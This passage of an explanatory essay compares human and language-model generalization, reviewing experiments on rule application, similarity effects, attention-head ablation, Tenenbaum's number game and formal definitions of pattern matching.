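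The researchers gave the same problems to 46 language models. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model from Google, gave the answers that best predicted people's, and it got 61% right. Across problem types, its preference for the right answer correlated closely with people's accuracy (0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match), but for the problems that differed by one noun the correlation was only 0.40.

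To find out whether people's errors were lapses of attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and repeated the problems its members got wrong. They estimate that people were nearly four times as likely to get a problem wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time. People also justified their wrong answers in writing. These results count against pure guessing, but Studdiford and Lupyan's account of the test is unclear. They give the size of the group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. They also describe repeating only the problems people had got wrong, although their estimate requires a comparison with problems people had got right.

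To look inside the models, the researchers made six variants of each problem. Three changed the right answer, for instance by replacing "North" with "South", and three left it alone, for instance by replacing the painting with a mountain. For each attention head, they copied its activity from the run on a variant into the run on the original and measured how far the model's answer moved. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if the variants that changed the right answer had more effect, and content-sensitive if the other variants did. They then disabled heads of each kind, starting with the most sensitive. Disabling content-sensitive heads quickly made the model less like people. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads affected the resemblance less than disabling random heads did. The pattern held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models generalize as people do because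 they match patterns.

Some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage to the models, because disabling the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect every later layer. Yang and colleagues guarded against this in their study of ABA patterns by comparing influential heads with others in the same layers, but Studdiford and Lupyan picked their random heads from anywhere in the model.

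### Whether these are errors, and whose

The result for stew is so lopsided that it calls for another explanation. People usually mention things for a reason, and listeners rely on this, as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out. If a speaker says that the stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove, a sensible listener will guess that Ali is about to heat the stew. Coffee, however, usually arrives hot and cools in the cup. On this reading, the people who chose "warmer" know how stoves work and have filled in the rest of the story. The story also doesn't settle the answer that the researchers count as correct, since stew at room temperature will get neither warmer nor colder. The researchers admit that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the likelier answer.

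A reversed version of the problem fits this explanation. When people read that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they usually worked out that the soup was on the table, and they no longer had to guess what Ali was trying to do. The explanation works less well for compass directions. Mentioning that someone turned around may suggest that something must have changed, but it suggests this as strongly for Chicago as for a painting. The objection is therefore strongest against the most striking result, and it does least to explain the compass result, a difference of six percentage points. Even where the objection holds, content still affected people's answers. They used what they knew about stew, as a theory of pattern matching predicts, though doing so may have been reasonable.

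The evidence from attention heads is about models. Studdiford and Lupyan say that they cannot directly probe what happens in people's minds, and they rely on the similarity between people's errors and models' errors to connect the two. But the models learned from text that people wrote, and could have picked up people's assumptions about stew and paintings without learning the process by which people apply them. If Gemma-4-12b depends on content-sensitive heads, it is more plausible that people depend on something similar, but an experiment on people would be much stronger evidence.

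The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% right) and GPT-5.2 (87%), scored well above the human average, and their mistakes were less like people's than those of weaker models. So a network can learn from human writing and avoid many human errors. This is some evidence against the view that models and people share a mechanism, unless that view applies only to some models. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the better models have learned to form abstractions that suit the task, perhaps through better training, without having more abstract representations in general, but they had no way to check this. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat, in that it wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that people found hard.

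The same result is awkward for critics of language models, who treat sensitivity to irrelevant content as a sign that a system is not reasoning, because people showed more of it on these problems than the best models did. (Tests that alter familiar problems give a fuller picture of the models.) But nobody gave these people a rule to apply. The prediction is about rules that people know and can state, so testing it takes a different kind of experiment.

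### Similarity to earlier examples

In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991), Allen and Brooks taught people to sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers" using a rule that never failed, of the form "it is a builder if it has at least two of these three features". After practicing on a small set of animals, people saw new ones that each closely resembled a practice animal. Some new animals belonged to the same category as the one they resembled, while others differed in just the feature that put them in the opposite category. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2006) recounts that people were slower or less accurate on the opposite-category animals, even though the rule is equally easy to apply to both kinds. In later experiments with this design, accuracy was often 20 to 40 percentage points lower on the opposite-category animals.

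Regehr and Brooks found in 1993 that the effect disappeared unless the features in the drawings formed a distinctive whole. *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos, 2002) raises a more basic objection, that applying a two-out-of-three rule already involves judging similarity. The rule describes an ideal builder with all three features, and people have to decide whether an animal is close enough to it. It is therefore less surprising that they also respond to similarities that are irrelevant to the rule. The rule is also fiddly, and people may fall back on memory when they lose track.

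To avoid both problems, Hahn and colleagues gave 91 students rules that a shape met only if it had every feature mentioned. One group had to accept any shape with an upside-down triangle at the side. The other group's rule also required a cross in the center and a curly line at the top. Everyone studied 12 examples three times each and then judged 96 new shapes, some of which closely resembled an example. Among shapes that fitted the rule, this resemblance depended only on features the rule did not mention.

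With the one-feature rule, students made errors on 2.8% of shapes, and similarity had no clear effect on shapes that fitted the rule. With the three-feature rule, they made errors on 7.6%. Among the shapes that fitted this rule, they wrongly rejected 61 that looked unlike the examples and 46 that looked like them. They were also slower to judge the unlike shapes, by 110 milliseconds in the first round and 37 milliseconds in the fourth. Similarity therefore seems to matter more when a rule takes more work to apply. However, a later experiment with one-feature rules did find that similarity affected error rates, by about five percentage points.

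That experiment was one of four by Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*. Paying attention to similarity could only hurt performance, yet similarity still affected people's responses, and the researchers concluded that this effect is not under conscious control. Without feedback, people took 62 milliseconds longer to accept a shape that fitted the rule if it looked unlike the examples. With feedback after each answer, they made fewer errors, but the delay was 114 milliseconds. Error rates across the studies ranged from 5% to 9%. Someone who ignored the rule and went by resemblance would have been wrong half the time, so people were mostly applying the rule.

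People do not seem to have been switching between applying the rule and consulting their memory of the examples according to how well each method worked. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes a computer simulation that chose on each trial between checking the rule and searching memory for a similar example. Without feedback, a version that searched memory on 10% of trials made about as many errors as people did and showed a delay of 46 milliseconds, close to people's 62. With feedback, the simulation learned to avoid memory because memory gave so many wrong answers, and its delay fell to 34 milliseconds, while people's was 114.

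Other psychologists still think that there are two systems. Ashby and Casale argue that experiments can affect learning by rule and learning by similarity separately, which would be surprising if a single process did both. For example, delaying feedback by a few seconds barely affected people learning a category with a simple verbal rule, but it impaired people learning one that required combining features in a way that is hard to describe. This is good evidence that people can learn categories in more than one way, but it does not show that the systems stay separate when people apply a rule. In Ashby's theory, the nonverbal system takes over only after it has been more successful than the verbal one, and *Ignore Similarity If You Can* points out that this cannot happen if the rule never fails.

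Another possible explanation of the delays is that the unlike shapes had parts that people had never seen in the examples. A new shape may simply take longer to look at, whatever the task. A waiter who knows the rule about dogs might take an extra moment over a hairless dog without deciding by its resemblance to earlier dogs. The errors in Allen and Brooks's design are harder to explain this way, because an animal in the wrong category was as close to its twin as an animal in the right one.

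### Rules from school

People may misapply a new rule because they haven't fully learned it, but they also misapply rules they have known for years. Almost every adult knows that a number is even if its last digit is even. Yet Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, even without time pressure. Some of them can state the rule in full. The first two digits of 798 are odd, but only the last digit matters. People make similar mistakes about triangles, often rejecting ones whose sides all have different lengths.

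Lupyan also found that a sizeable minority of people think 400 is "more even" than 798. This is weaker evidence, because people can rate some even numbers as better examples than others and still say that being even is all or nothing, as Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*. Similarly, someone can think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin without doubting that penguins are birds. A better test is whether such impressions affect decisions that should depend only on the rule. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes a test of this kind by Lupyan. People considered a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every contestant had the same chance of winning. They tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

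People should come closest to following rules regardless of appearances when they do algebra. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) asked 51 students whether equations such as the ones below were true whatever numbers the letters stood for. The instructions reminded the students to multiply before adding, and they saw a check mark or a cross after every answer.

| Equation | If you multiply first | If you add first |
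|---|---|---|
| a × b + c × d = d × c + b × a | True | True |
| a × b + c × d = b × c + a × d | False | False |
| a × b + c × d = c × d + a × b | True | False |
| a × b + c × d = a × c + b × d | False | True |

Someone who mistakenly added first would still get the right answer for the first two equations, but the wrong one for the last two. Landy and Goldstone then varied the spacing, which has no mathematical meaning. They sometimes put the letters to be multiplied close together, and sometimes the letters to be added, as in "a × b+c × d".

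The researchers set aside seven students who did badly even with normal spacing. On equations that depended on the order of operations, the other 44 were right about 94% of the time when the spacing matched the rule. When the spacing suggested adding first, their accuracy fell by 38.7 percentage points to about 55%, little better than guessing. On equations like the first two in the table, spacing changed accuracy by only two points. So the odd spacing affected the one step for which students needed the rule, rather than just making the equations harder to read or remember. It affected 43 of the 44 students.

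Students might have read the gaps as parentheses. To test this, Landy and Goldstone kept the spacing normal and put ovals around groups of symbols, and in another experiment they made neighboring terms look alike. Both changes again affected mainly the equations that depended on the order of operations, though making terms look alike had a smaller effect. In ordinary writing, spacing is a useful guide to grouping, because people and many fonts leave less space around multiplication signs than around plus signs. The students had learned a surface feature that usually goes with the right grouping, much as the new waiter learned to look for leads. The feature misled them even though they knew the rule, which the waiter did not.

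Knowing how to calculate in one setting may not help much in another. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Many of these children were good at working out prices in their heads but, as KQED reported, did poorly on simple classroom problems. The researchers also tested schoolchildren who did not work in markets. These children were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. The schoolchildren used long written calculations and had trouble combining operations.

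The two groups of children had probably learned different methods. Neither had necessarily learned a general rule and then failed to apply it, so what looks like a huge content effect is not quite the same as being misled by spacing. A child who adds up prices by breaking them into convenient amounts may not know what to do with a column of digits. The study is better evidence that people can calculate well for years without learning the general rule that an observer would assume they know. In that respect, the children are like a model that does well on one kind of test and badly on another that uses the same mathematics.

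### Rules that content affects less

The experiments so far suggest that similarity and content often influence how people apply a rule they know. But there is also evidence that people apply some rules across different kinds of content, much as a calculator does. In *The Case for Rules in Reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight signs that people are using an abstract rule and not just comparing a problem with earlier ones.

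1. They do as well with unfamiliar material as with familiar material.
2. They do as well with abstract material as with concrete material.
3. Early in learning, they apply the rule to exceptions.
4. They do worse on problems that require more rules.
5. They find a problem easier if they have just solved another with the same rule.
6. They mention the rule, or part of it, when thinking aloud.
7. They get better at particular problems after learning the rule in abstract form.
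8. Training in one subject helps them as much in other subjects as in the same one.

Smith, Langston and Nisbett reviewed research on several rules and found substantial evidence that people use four kinds. One was modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", which people make reliably even about things they have never heard of. The others were rules about permission and obligation, rules about cause and effect, and the statistical principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. They found much less support for modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". This helps explain how people respond to Wason's cards. Nearly everyone turns over the A, which takes modus ponens, but seeing why to turn over the 7 takes something like modus tollens. The version about beer is easier, perhaps because people can use a rule about permission instead.

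The statistical principle gives the clearest example of transfer. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people about sample size using examples from one kind of problem, and the training helped them about as much with other kinds. In a later study, Fong and Nisbett found that after two weeks people did better on the kind they had trained on than on other kinds, where they kept only some of the benefit. They may have learned a general rule and then needed a familiar kind of problem to remind them of it.

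These signs are good evidence against surface matching but weaker evidence against abstract pattern completion, because a system that responds to roles and relations can show several of them. Llama3-70B completed ABA patterns with arbitrary words, which is close to showing the first two signs, and networks can also apply a regularity to exceptions. Most of what Smith, Langston and Nisbett found is therefore compatible with the view that people complete abstract patterns, though it is harder to reconcile with the view that those patterns depend on familiar content.

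The English past tense allows a test of this with a rule that speakers use constantly but seldom state. Most verbs add "-ed", but some families of verbs do something else, as in "sing, sang" and "ring, rang". Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, gave people invented verbs that sounded more or less like real ones. People were happy to give "spling" an irregular past tense such as "splung", but became less willing as the verbs sounded less like the irregular family, as one would expect if they were going by similarity. However, they were about as ready to add "-ed" to odd-sounding verbs like "ploamph" as to ordinary-sounding ones, once Prasada and Pinker allowed for the odd verbs themselves sounding bad. An early network that had learned the past tense from examples could go badly wrong on unfamiliar verbs, and turned "mail" into "membled".

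Prasada and Pinker took this to show that people have a rule for "-ed" and a memory for irregular verbs. But Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, found that people liked regular past tenses better for invented verbs whose sounds occur in real verbs that are always regular, so similarity mattered for "-ed" too. The model that best predicted people's judgments used many rules of different scope, rather than a single rule that ignores content or a search for the nearest example. Some of its rules applied to almost any verb, and others to verbs with particular sounds. It did better than a model that simply compared new verbs with old ones.

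### Competence and performance

Defenders of human rule-following can explain errors using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired accountant who makes a mistake in addition still knows how to add. Similarly, someone who calls 798 odd may know the right rule but fail to apply it because of haste, distraction or limited memory. If so, errors show the limits within which people apply rules, and people might still apply them quite differently from a system that only matches patterns.

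Studdiford and Lupyan answer that lapses should be sporadic, whereas the errors they found were consistent and predictable. This rules out some lapses, but performance can also fail consistently. Almost everyone has trouble with the sentence "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but the trouble goes away when they work through it on paper: the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Chomsky's followers say that people know the grammar but are limited by memory. The justifications that people wrote for their wrong answers don't settle whether the errors were failures of performance either, since people can make up a reason after answering.

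Changing the conditions gives more useful evidence. If haste or an overloaded memory causes an error, then more time, a pencil and a reason to be careful should remove it. Lupyan's finding that people misjudge 798 even without time pressure therefore counts against haste, though not against carelessness. Landy and Goldstone set no time limit, but they asked students to be quick, and correct answers took a little over two seconds on average. A further test would be to have students add parentheses to each equation before judging it. If the effect of spacing then disappeared, that would suggest they knew the rule but had been relying on a shortcut. If they put the parentheses where the spacing suggested, it would be hard to argue that they knew the rule but could not express it.

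In the algebra experiment, spacing had a large effect when the answer depended on the order of operations and almost none otherwise, although every equation required students to keep track of the same number of letters. A general shortage of attention should make people worse at every part of a task, so overload alone does not explain this pattern. Something about the layout was influencing how students applied this particular rule, and practice with feedback on hundreds of equations did not eliminate this influence.

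The best evidence on the other side is that people can often see their mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that someone who gets the painting wrong can step back and realize it. If a person who has called 798 odd looks at the last digit and says "of course, it's even", they accept the rule, and their answer was wrong by their own standard. They therefore have the rule in some sense, but it may not have guided them when they made the mistake, and it may not guide them when they get such questions right. They might judge most numbers by a quick impression and use the rule only to check.

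A claim about competence is therefore testable only if it specifies when the person should succeed. Otherwise, researchers could attribute any failure to performance, and no experiment could show that someone lacked a rule. The same applies to machines. *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should consider whether a machine failed because it lacked an ability or because of how they tested it. It would be inconsistent to excuse a student misled by spacing but treat a model's error on a reworded problem as proof that it has no rule.

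In Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison, DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and people got 71%, but they worked under different conditions. Studdiford and Lupyan told the models to reply with only the missing word or phrase, but DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. The people read each problem on a screen and pressed a key. Some of the gap may be the difference between reasoning with and without scratch paper. Testing this would require asking people to write down where the stew is, where the heat is, and what follows before they choose.

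## Attempts to define the difference exactly

The experiments with shapes and invented animals, which set a rule against resemblance to see which one people followed, assumed that the two differ. It is easy to argue that they don't. For any rule, we can count two cases as similar if the rule gives them the same answer and dissimilar otherwise. Someone who goes by similarity in this sense will apply the rule perfectly. Conversely, "find the most similar earlier case and repeat its answer" is itself a rule. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, call this the mimicry argument and propose a definition that they hoped would escape it.

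### Strict and partial matching

Suppose someone meets a large, brown, furry animal that barks and has teeth. They could classify it with a stored rule, such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", or they could recall the most similar animal and give the new one the same name. Both methods match the new animal to something in memory, but Hahn and Chater point out that the matching differs in two ways. A rule's condition must match strictly, so the animal either meets it or doesn't, while similarity allows partial matches, which can be better or worse. The rule's condition is also more abstract than the new animal, because it leaves out size, color and teeth, whereas the remembered animal has about as much detail as the new one.

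The same piece of knowledge can be used as a rule or as a basis for similarity. The fact that monkeys like bananas works as a rule when someone applies it to a particular monkey, and as a basis for similarity when someone guesses that gorillas like bananas too. How abstract the knowledge is doesn't determine which way it is used. A rule can mention tiny details, provided that the cases contain even more, and people can judge the similarity of things as abstract as the logical forms of two sentences. So although the circuit in Llama3-70B that completes ABA patterns has abstract labels for roles, that alone does not make it a rule-following circuit in Hahn and Chater's sense. The labels also contain traces of particular words, which suggests that the matching is not entirely strict.

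Strictness and abstraction can vary separately, which gives four combinations. In the restaurant they might look like this:

| | Knowledge leaves out detail | Knowledge is as detailed as the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Must match completely | Rule: refuse any party with a dog | Memory bank: refuse last Tuesday's party if it returns exactly as it was |
| May match partly | Prototype: refuse a party with most of the typical features (dog, barking, lead) | Similarity: treat a party like the most similar earlier one |

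A memory bank does not help with new cases. A prototype of this kind, a list of typical features, is harder to classify. In some theories, similarity depends on the number of shared features, so an animal can be compared with the list as easily as with another animal. Other theories represent animals as points in a space and categories as regions, without defining a distance between a point and a region. Hahn and Chater leave the classification open because the label matters little.

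Their definition does answer the mimicry argument. The artificial measure of similarity built from a rule has only two values, and it rates cases that differ in every other respect as perfectly similar, so it isn't similarity in the ordinary sense. A program that compares cases might store its formula for similarity as a rule, but that rule would be so general that we would learn nothing about how the program handles dogs by calling it "rule-based".

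Allen and Brooks's rule that a builder has at least two of three features is a harder case for the definition. One system could store that statement and check each animal against it. Another could store an ideal builder with all three features and accept animals that are close enough to it. A simple network could add up the features and respond when the total passes a threshold. All three would classify every animal the same way. On Hahn and Chater's account, the first applies a rule, the second uses similarity, and the network does neither, because it does not match the animal to anything it has stored.

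Hahn and Chater say the same of the standard neural networks of the time. Such a network does not keep its past cases or compare a new case with its weights; activity flows through it. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but this does not show that the network compares them, just as similar rocks make similar splashes without the water comparing the rocks. If this were true of language models, critics would be wrong to say that they match patterns, and defenders would be wrong to say that they apply rules. But a transformer's attention heads do compare parts of a text, and the match can be better or worse. So a transformer may well use similarity, in Hahn and Chater's sense, on examples in its input, even if it does not do so with what it learned in training.

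The definition describes only a single step. A waiter can apply "No dogs permitted" as a strict match only after deciding that the animal is a dog. If someone arrives with a cross between a dog and a wolf, that decision may depend on how much the animal resembles other dogs. The waiter then applies the strict rule to the result of a partial match. This is not a problem for Hahn and Chater, who expect thinking to mix the two, as legal systems mix statutes with precedents. They doubt that either could work alone. Researchers in artificial intelligence had found it nearly impossible to write down rules for common sense, with all their exceptions. Programs that go by similarity have trouble with irrelevant features, such as the color of a dog's lead, because these affect the comparison as much as relevant ones. The number of examples a simple program of this kind needs to reach a given accuracy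 grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features.

The definition therefore preserves a difference in kind, which matters even between systems that currently give the same answers. If the owner changes the sign to "No pets permitted", a waiter who stores the rule can replace one word and refuse a parrot that evening. A waiter who works from remembered parties has no rule to edit and will need new examples. But this second waiter learns more easily from experience, because he only has to remember one more party, while the first may have to work out which of many possible changes to the rule would explain a surprising case.

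### One scale for both

Emmanuel Pothos, a psychologist who had worked with Hahn on the experiments with shapes, argued in 2005 that rules are a special case of similarity. On this view, judging a case always means comparing some of its properties with stored ones. We call the process a rule when a few properties decide the judgment, and similarity when most of them count about equally. Deciding that something is red takes one property, while deciding that it is a telephone takes many, including its shape, its weight and whether it carries speech. Fewer properties leave less room for doubt, which would explain why rules seem more certain. A waiter who at first gives equal weight to the dog, the barking, the lead and the size of the party might gradually come to ignore everything except the dog, and would then have moved from similarity to a rule without switching to a new process.

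Psychologists still disagreed about rules when *How do we generalize?*, a review of the field, was published in 2021. Some regarded them as similarity with all the attention on one dimension, and others as a separate mechanism.

One problem with counting properties is that some rules use many of them. An airline may have a rule that a plane can take off only if all forty items on a checklist are in order. This is clearly a rule, although it takes nearly everything into account. It is also unclear what counts as one property. In a food allergy experiment that the review describes, people had seen that two foods could each cause a reaction alone but be safe together. They then learned that a new food, A, caused a reaction, and had to predict what would happen if someone ate it with another food, B. Some predicted a reaction because the combination resembled A. Others applied the rule and predicted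 that it would be safe. Pothos classed the second group as using a rule because a single property, roughly "causes a reaction only on its own", outweighed the rest. But that property just restates the rule. If any rule can be restated as a property, every rule uses just one, and the number of properties depends on the vocabulary of whoever is counting.

In a reply published with Pothos's paper, Hahn objected that Pothos had turned what used to be evidence for the distinction into its definition. Suppose two people see the string MSSX and must decide whether MSSSX belongs with it. One counts the letters that differ and accepts the string because there is only one. The other accepts it because they think any number of S's may come between an M and an X. Both have considered every letter, so Pothos's measure does not distinguish them. If they are then shown MSSSSSSX, the first person may reject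 it as too different while the second accepts it, and Pothos would now say that the second was using a rule. Yet the second person reasoned the same way about both strings, and could have told us so from the start.

Pothos answered that more evidence gives a more accurate description, and that we can then say "it turns out the person was using Rules". That sounds right, but it supports Hahn, because if we learn from the longer string what the second person was doing all along, there was already a fact about it that the answers had not yet shown. Pothos could instead deny that there is any such fact beyond the pattern of answers, but then whether the same procedure counts as a rule depends on which strings the experimenter happens to include.

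### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) also places rules and similarity on one scale, but defines the scale in a way that allows exact predictions. In its experiment, a computer program accepted some of the numbers from 1 to 100. Eight people saw one or more of the accepted numbers and rated how likely the program was to accept others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted powers of two and no other numbers. But after 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples. The same people seemed to use similarity in some rounds and a rule in others.

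Tenenbaum explains both with one calculation. The learner starts with many hypotheses about which set of numbers the program accepts. Call the true set C, the examples X, and a hypothesis h. The probability that the program accepts a new number y is the total probability of all the hypotheses that contain y:

P(y in C | X) = the sum of P(h | X) over every h that contains y

The probability of a hypothesis given the examples, P(h | X), is its prior probability multiplied by the chance that it would have produced those examples, scaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. If h contains |h| numbers and the program picks examples from it at random, each example has a chance of 1/|h|, so n examples have a chance of (1/|h|)^n. If any example lies outside h, the chance of producing them all is zero.

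Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger set therefore favors the smaller one. There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. The example 16 has a 1/6 chance of being drawn from the powers of two and a 1/50 chance of being drawn from the even numbers, which favors the powers of two by about 8 to 1. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 together favor them by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. All four examples are even, but drawing only powers of two would be a strange coincidence if every even number was available.

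To see how similarity turns into a rule, add a third hypothesis, the 9 numbers from 12 to 20, and suppose that the learner initially finds all three equally likely. The formula gives these probabilities that the program will accept a number:

| New number | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63% | 100% |
| 18 | 44% | 0.02% |
| 17 | 37% | 0% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.02% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% |

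After one example, several hypotheses are still plausible, and a number scores higher if it belongs to more of them or to more probable ones. This looks like similarity, since 18, which is even and close to 16, scores higher than 10, which is only even. After four examples, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and the learner seems to follow a rule. The calculation is the same in both columns. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, the probability remains spread over many intervals, so the answers stay graded. For example, the 8 numbers from 16 to 23 fit, but so do the 10 numbers from 15 to 24, and four examples favor the smaller set by only about 2.4 to 1.

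Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses, nearly all of them intervals, and it accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings. He compared it with two simpler versions. The first considers only which hypotheses fit the examples, regardless of the size of the sets, as some theories of similarity do. It never confidently excludes 10, because the even numbers fit all four examples as well as the powers of two do. This version accounted for 74% of the variation. The second uses only the smallest set that fits, like a learner who always jumps to a rule, so after seeing only 16 it accepts no other number. It accounted for 47%. The ratings came from only eight people, but the full model also did better than both simpler versions in an experiment where people learned an invented word from pictures of animals and other objects.

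So this looks like a difference of degree, between spreading belief over many hypotheses and concentrating it on one. Tenenbaum thought the old distinction might still be useful. The full calculation is laborious, and the brain might approximate it with two shortcuts that resemble the simpler versions, each used where it works best. The brain would then have two mechanisms, each handling part of the same calculation.

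The model leaves more unexplained than its fit to the data suggests. Consider the hypothesis "powers of two, except 4 and 32". It contains only 2, 8, 16 and 64, so it fits the four examples even better than the powers of two, by about 5 to 1. The learner avoids it only by thinking it very unlikely beforehand or never considering it. Tenenbaum leaves such sets out because people find them implausible, which is reasonable, but it means that the model takes for granted a learner who already regards "powers of two" as a natural idea and the version with exceptions as a silly one. Much of what we mean by understanding a principle is already in that starting point. (Any finite set of answers fits endlessly many rules, a problem that returns when we ask what guides a person's behavior.)

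On this account, the new waiter's mistake about leads could also be good reasoning from misleading evidence. Suppose half the dogs in the neighborhood wear leather leads. If the restaurant refused all dogs, ten refused dogs would all be on leather leads only about once in a thousand times. The week's examples would therefore favor "dogs on leather leads" over "dogs" by about 1,000 to 1. It would be reasonable for the waiter to go by the lead unless he was already very confident that leads do not matter, as a person who knows why restaurants refuse dogs would be. The principled and the superficial learner may therefore reason in the same way from different prior beliefs.

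Because the model needs only a system's answers, researchers can also fit it to machines. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the number game to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and compared its answers with people's on the same 255 sets of examples. One setting of Tenenbaum's model is the share of initial belief that goes to mathematical rules instead of intervals. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so on this measure the language model relied on rules more than people did. After a single example, however, it rarely accepted anything but that example. Among the versions tested, the one that uses only the smallest set that contains the examples fitted o1-mini best and people worst. Even that version fitted o1-mini loosely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch between predicted and actual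 answers was 0.42 for o1-mini, compared with 0.30 for people under their best settings of the full model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model gave less systematic answers.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also seem to settle on one answer more than people do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released up to April 2026 and found that a model's answers varied little from one run to the next. Part of the contrast may come from how people and models were compared. In the data that Bazigaran and Sohn used, each person answered yes or no, and the researchers averaged over at least nine people. If some people were sure of one rule and others were sure of another, the average would look graded although nobody was in doubt. Ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. Tenenbaum's participants rated probabilities,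 which is better evidence that individuals hedge, though he too reported averages.

Tenenbaum's model doesn't capture everything people do in the game either. To find out what it was missing, researchers trained a network to imitate the model and then trained the network further on people's answers (*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, 2026).

### Which parts can be swapped

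Hahn, Chater and Tenenbaum were trying to define rules and similarity. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching itself, and in a way that predicts where it will fail. Their idea is that a pattern matcher learns which parts of an input are interchangeable. Imagine a code that turns three words into a number, and a learner who has seen these five examples:

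| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| red cup moon | 7 |
| blue key moon | 7 |
| red cup salt | 4 |
| red cup rain | 9 |
| green hat rain | 2 |

"Red cup" and "blue key" gave the same number when followed by "moon". If they are interchangeable, "blue key salt" should give 4 and "blue key rain" should give 9, although the learner has seen neither. The examples don't determine the number for "green hat salt", because "green hat" and "red cup" gave different numbers when followed by "rain", so the learner can't swap them, and there is nothing else to swap.

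The code works in two steps that the learner never sees. The first two words determine a hidden value, which together with the third word determines the number. "Red cup" and "blue key" happen to have the same hidden value. Ordinary questions can have this structure. To name the currency of the country where Chopin was born, one first has to identify the country, and any other description of Poland would lead to the same answer.

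Chang and colleagues call two parts functionally equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same result in all of them. The number k sets how much evidence the learner needs. The coverage of the training data consists of the training inputs and every input that can be made from them by replacing parts with functionally equivalent ones, in one step or several. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization by such replacements, so a system that only matches patterns cannot be relied on outside the coverage.

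They tested this by training GPT-2, an early type of language model, from scratch on codes of this kind. They filled in the tables for both steps at random so that the model could not exploit any other regularity. With 50 possible words, its accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long they trained it. Inside the coverage, accuracy depended on the amount of evidence. If one shared context counts as enough, 5,000 training examples already covered every test input whose separate steps had appeared in training, but in practice the model needed more evidence than that. With 10,000 examples, it quickly learned inputs with many shared contexts behind them but still did poorly on the others after very long training. Word pairs with the same hidden value came to have similar patterns of activity inside the network, and the similarity was greater when the evidence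 was stronger.

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. For a code with n words, the number of training examples must grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where k is the number of shared contexts the learner needs. With two contexts the exponent is 2.25, and they measured 2.26 in GPT-2. At that rate, doubling the vocabulary takes nearly five times as many examples. Making the network about twenty times larger hardly changed the result, and Mamba, which has a different design, followed a similar law. For codes with three steps, the exponent rose to 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when they trained the model to write out the hidden values before answering.

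Because the tables were random, nothing in the training data indicated the answers outside the coverage, and a brilliant person would also have been right about 2% of the time. The models' failure there confirms that the codes left no other way to succeed, but it cannot show that models are worse than people at going beyond the coverage. The results inside the coverage are more informative about the models, because the training data contained the evidence they needed and they were slow to use it.

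They did particularly badly on a code in which the second word was used both to find the hidden value and in the final step. "Red cup" and "blue key" are not interchangeable in this code even if they have the same hidden value, because "cup" and "key" can affect the number in different ways. Only pairs with the same second word can be swapped. GPT-2 failed to master this code in normal training even after seeing most possible combinations. After extremely long training it reached 96%, but it had formed separate representations for each second word instead of a single one for each hidden value. Training it to write out the hidden values helped but did not solve the problem.

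Real tasks are rarely random, and Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalize. One relies on a general property of an operation. A learner who knows that order doesn't matter in addition can go from 3 + 5 to 5 + 3 without having seen examples that show the two are interchangeable. The other relies on the same operation being used in several steps, so that what a learner finds out about it in one step also helps in another. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A" because no example shows that the two are interchangeable, so the models would need to know a general property to succeed.

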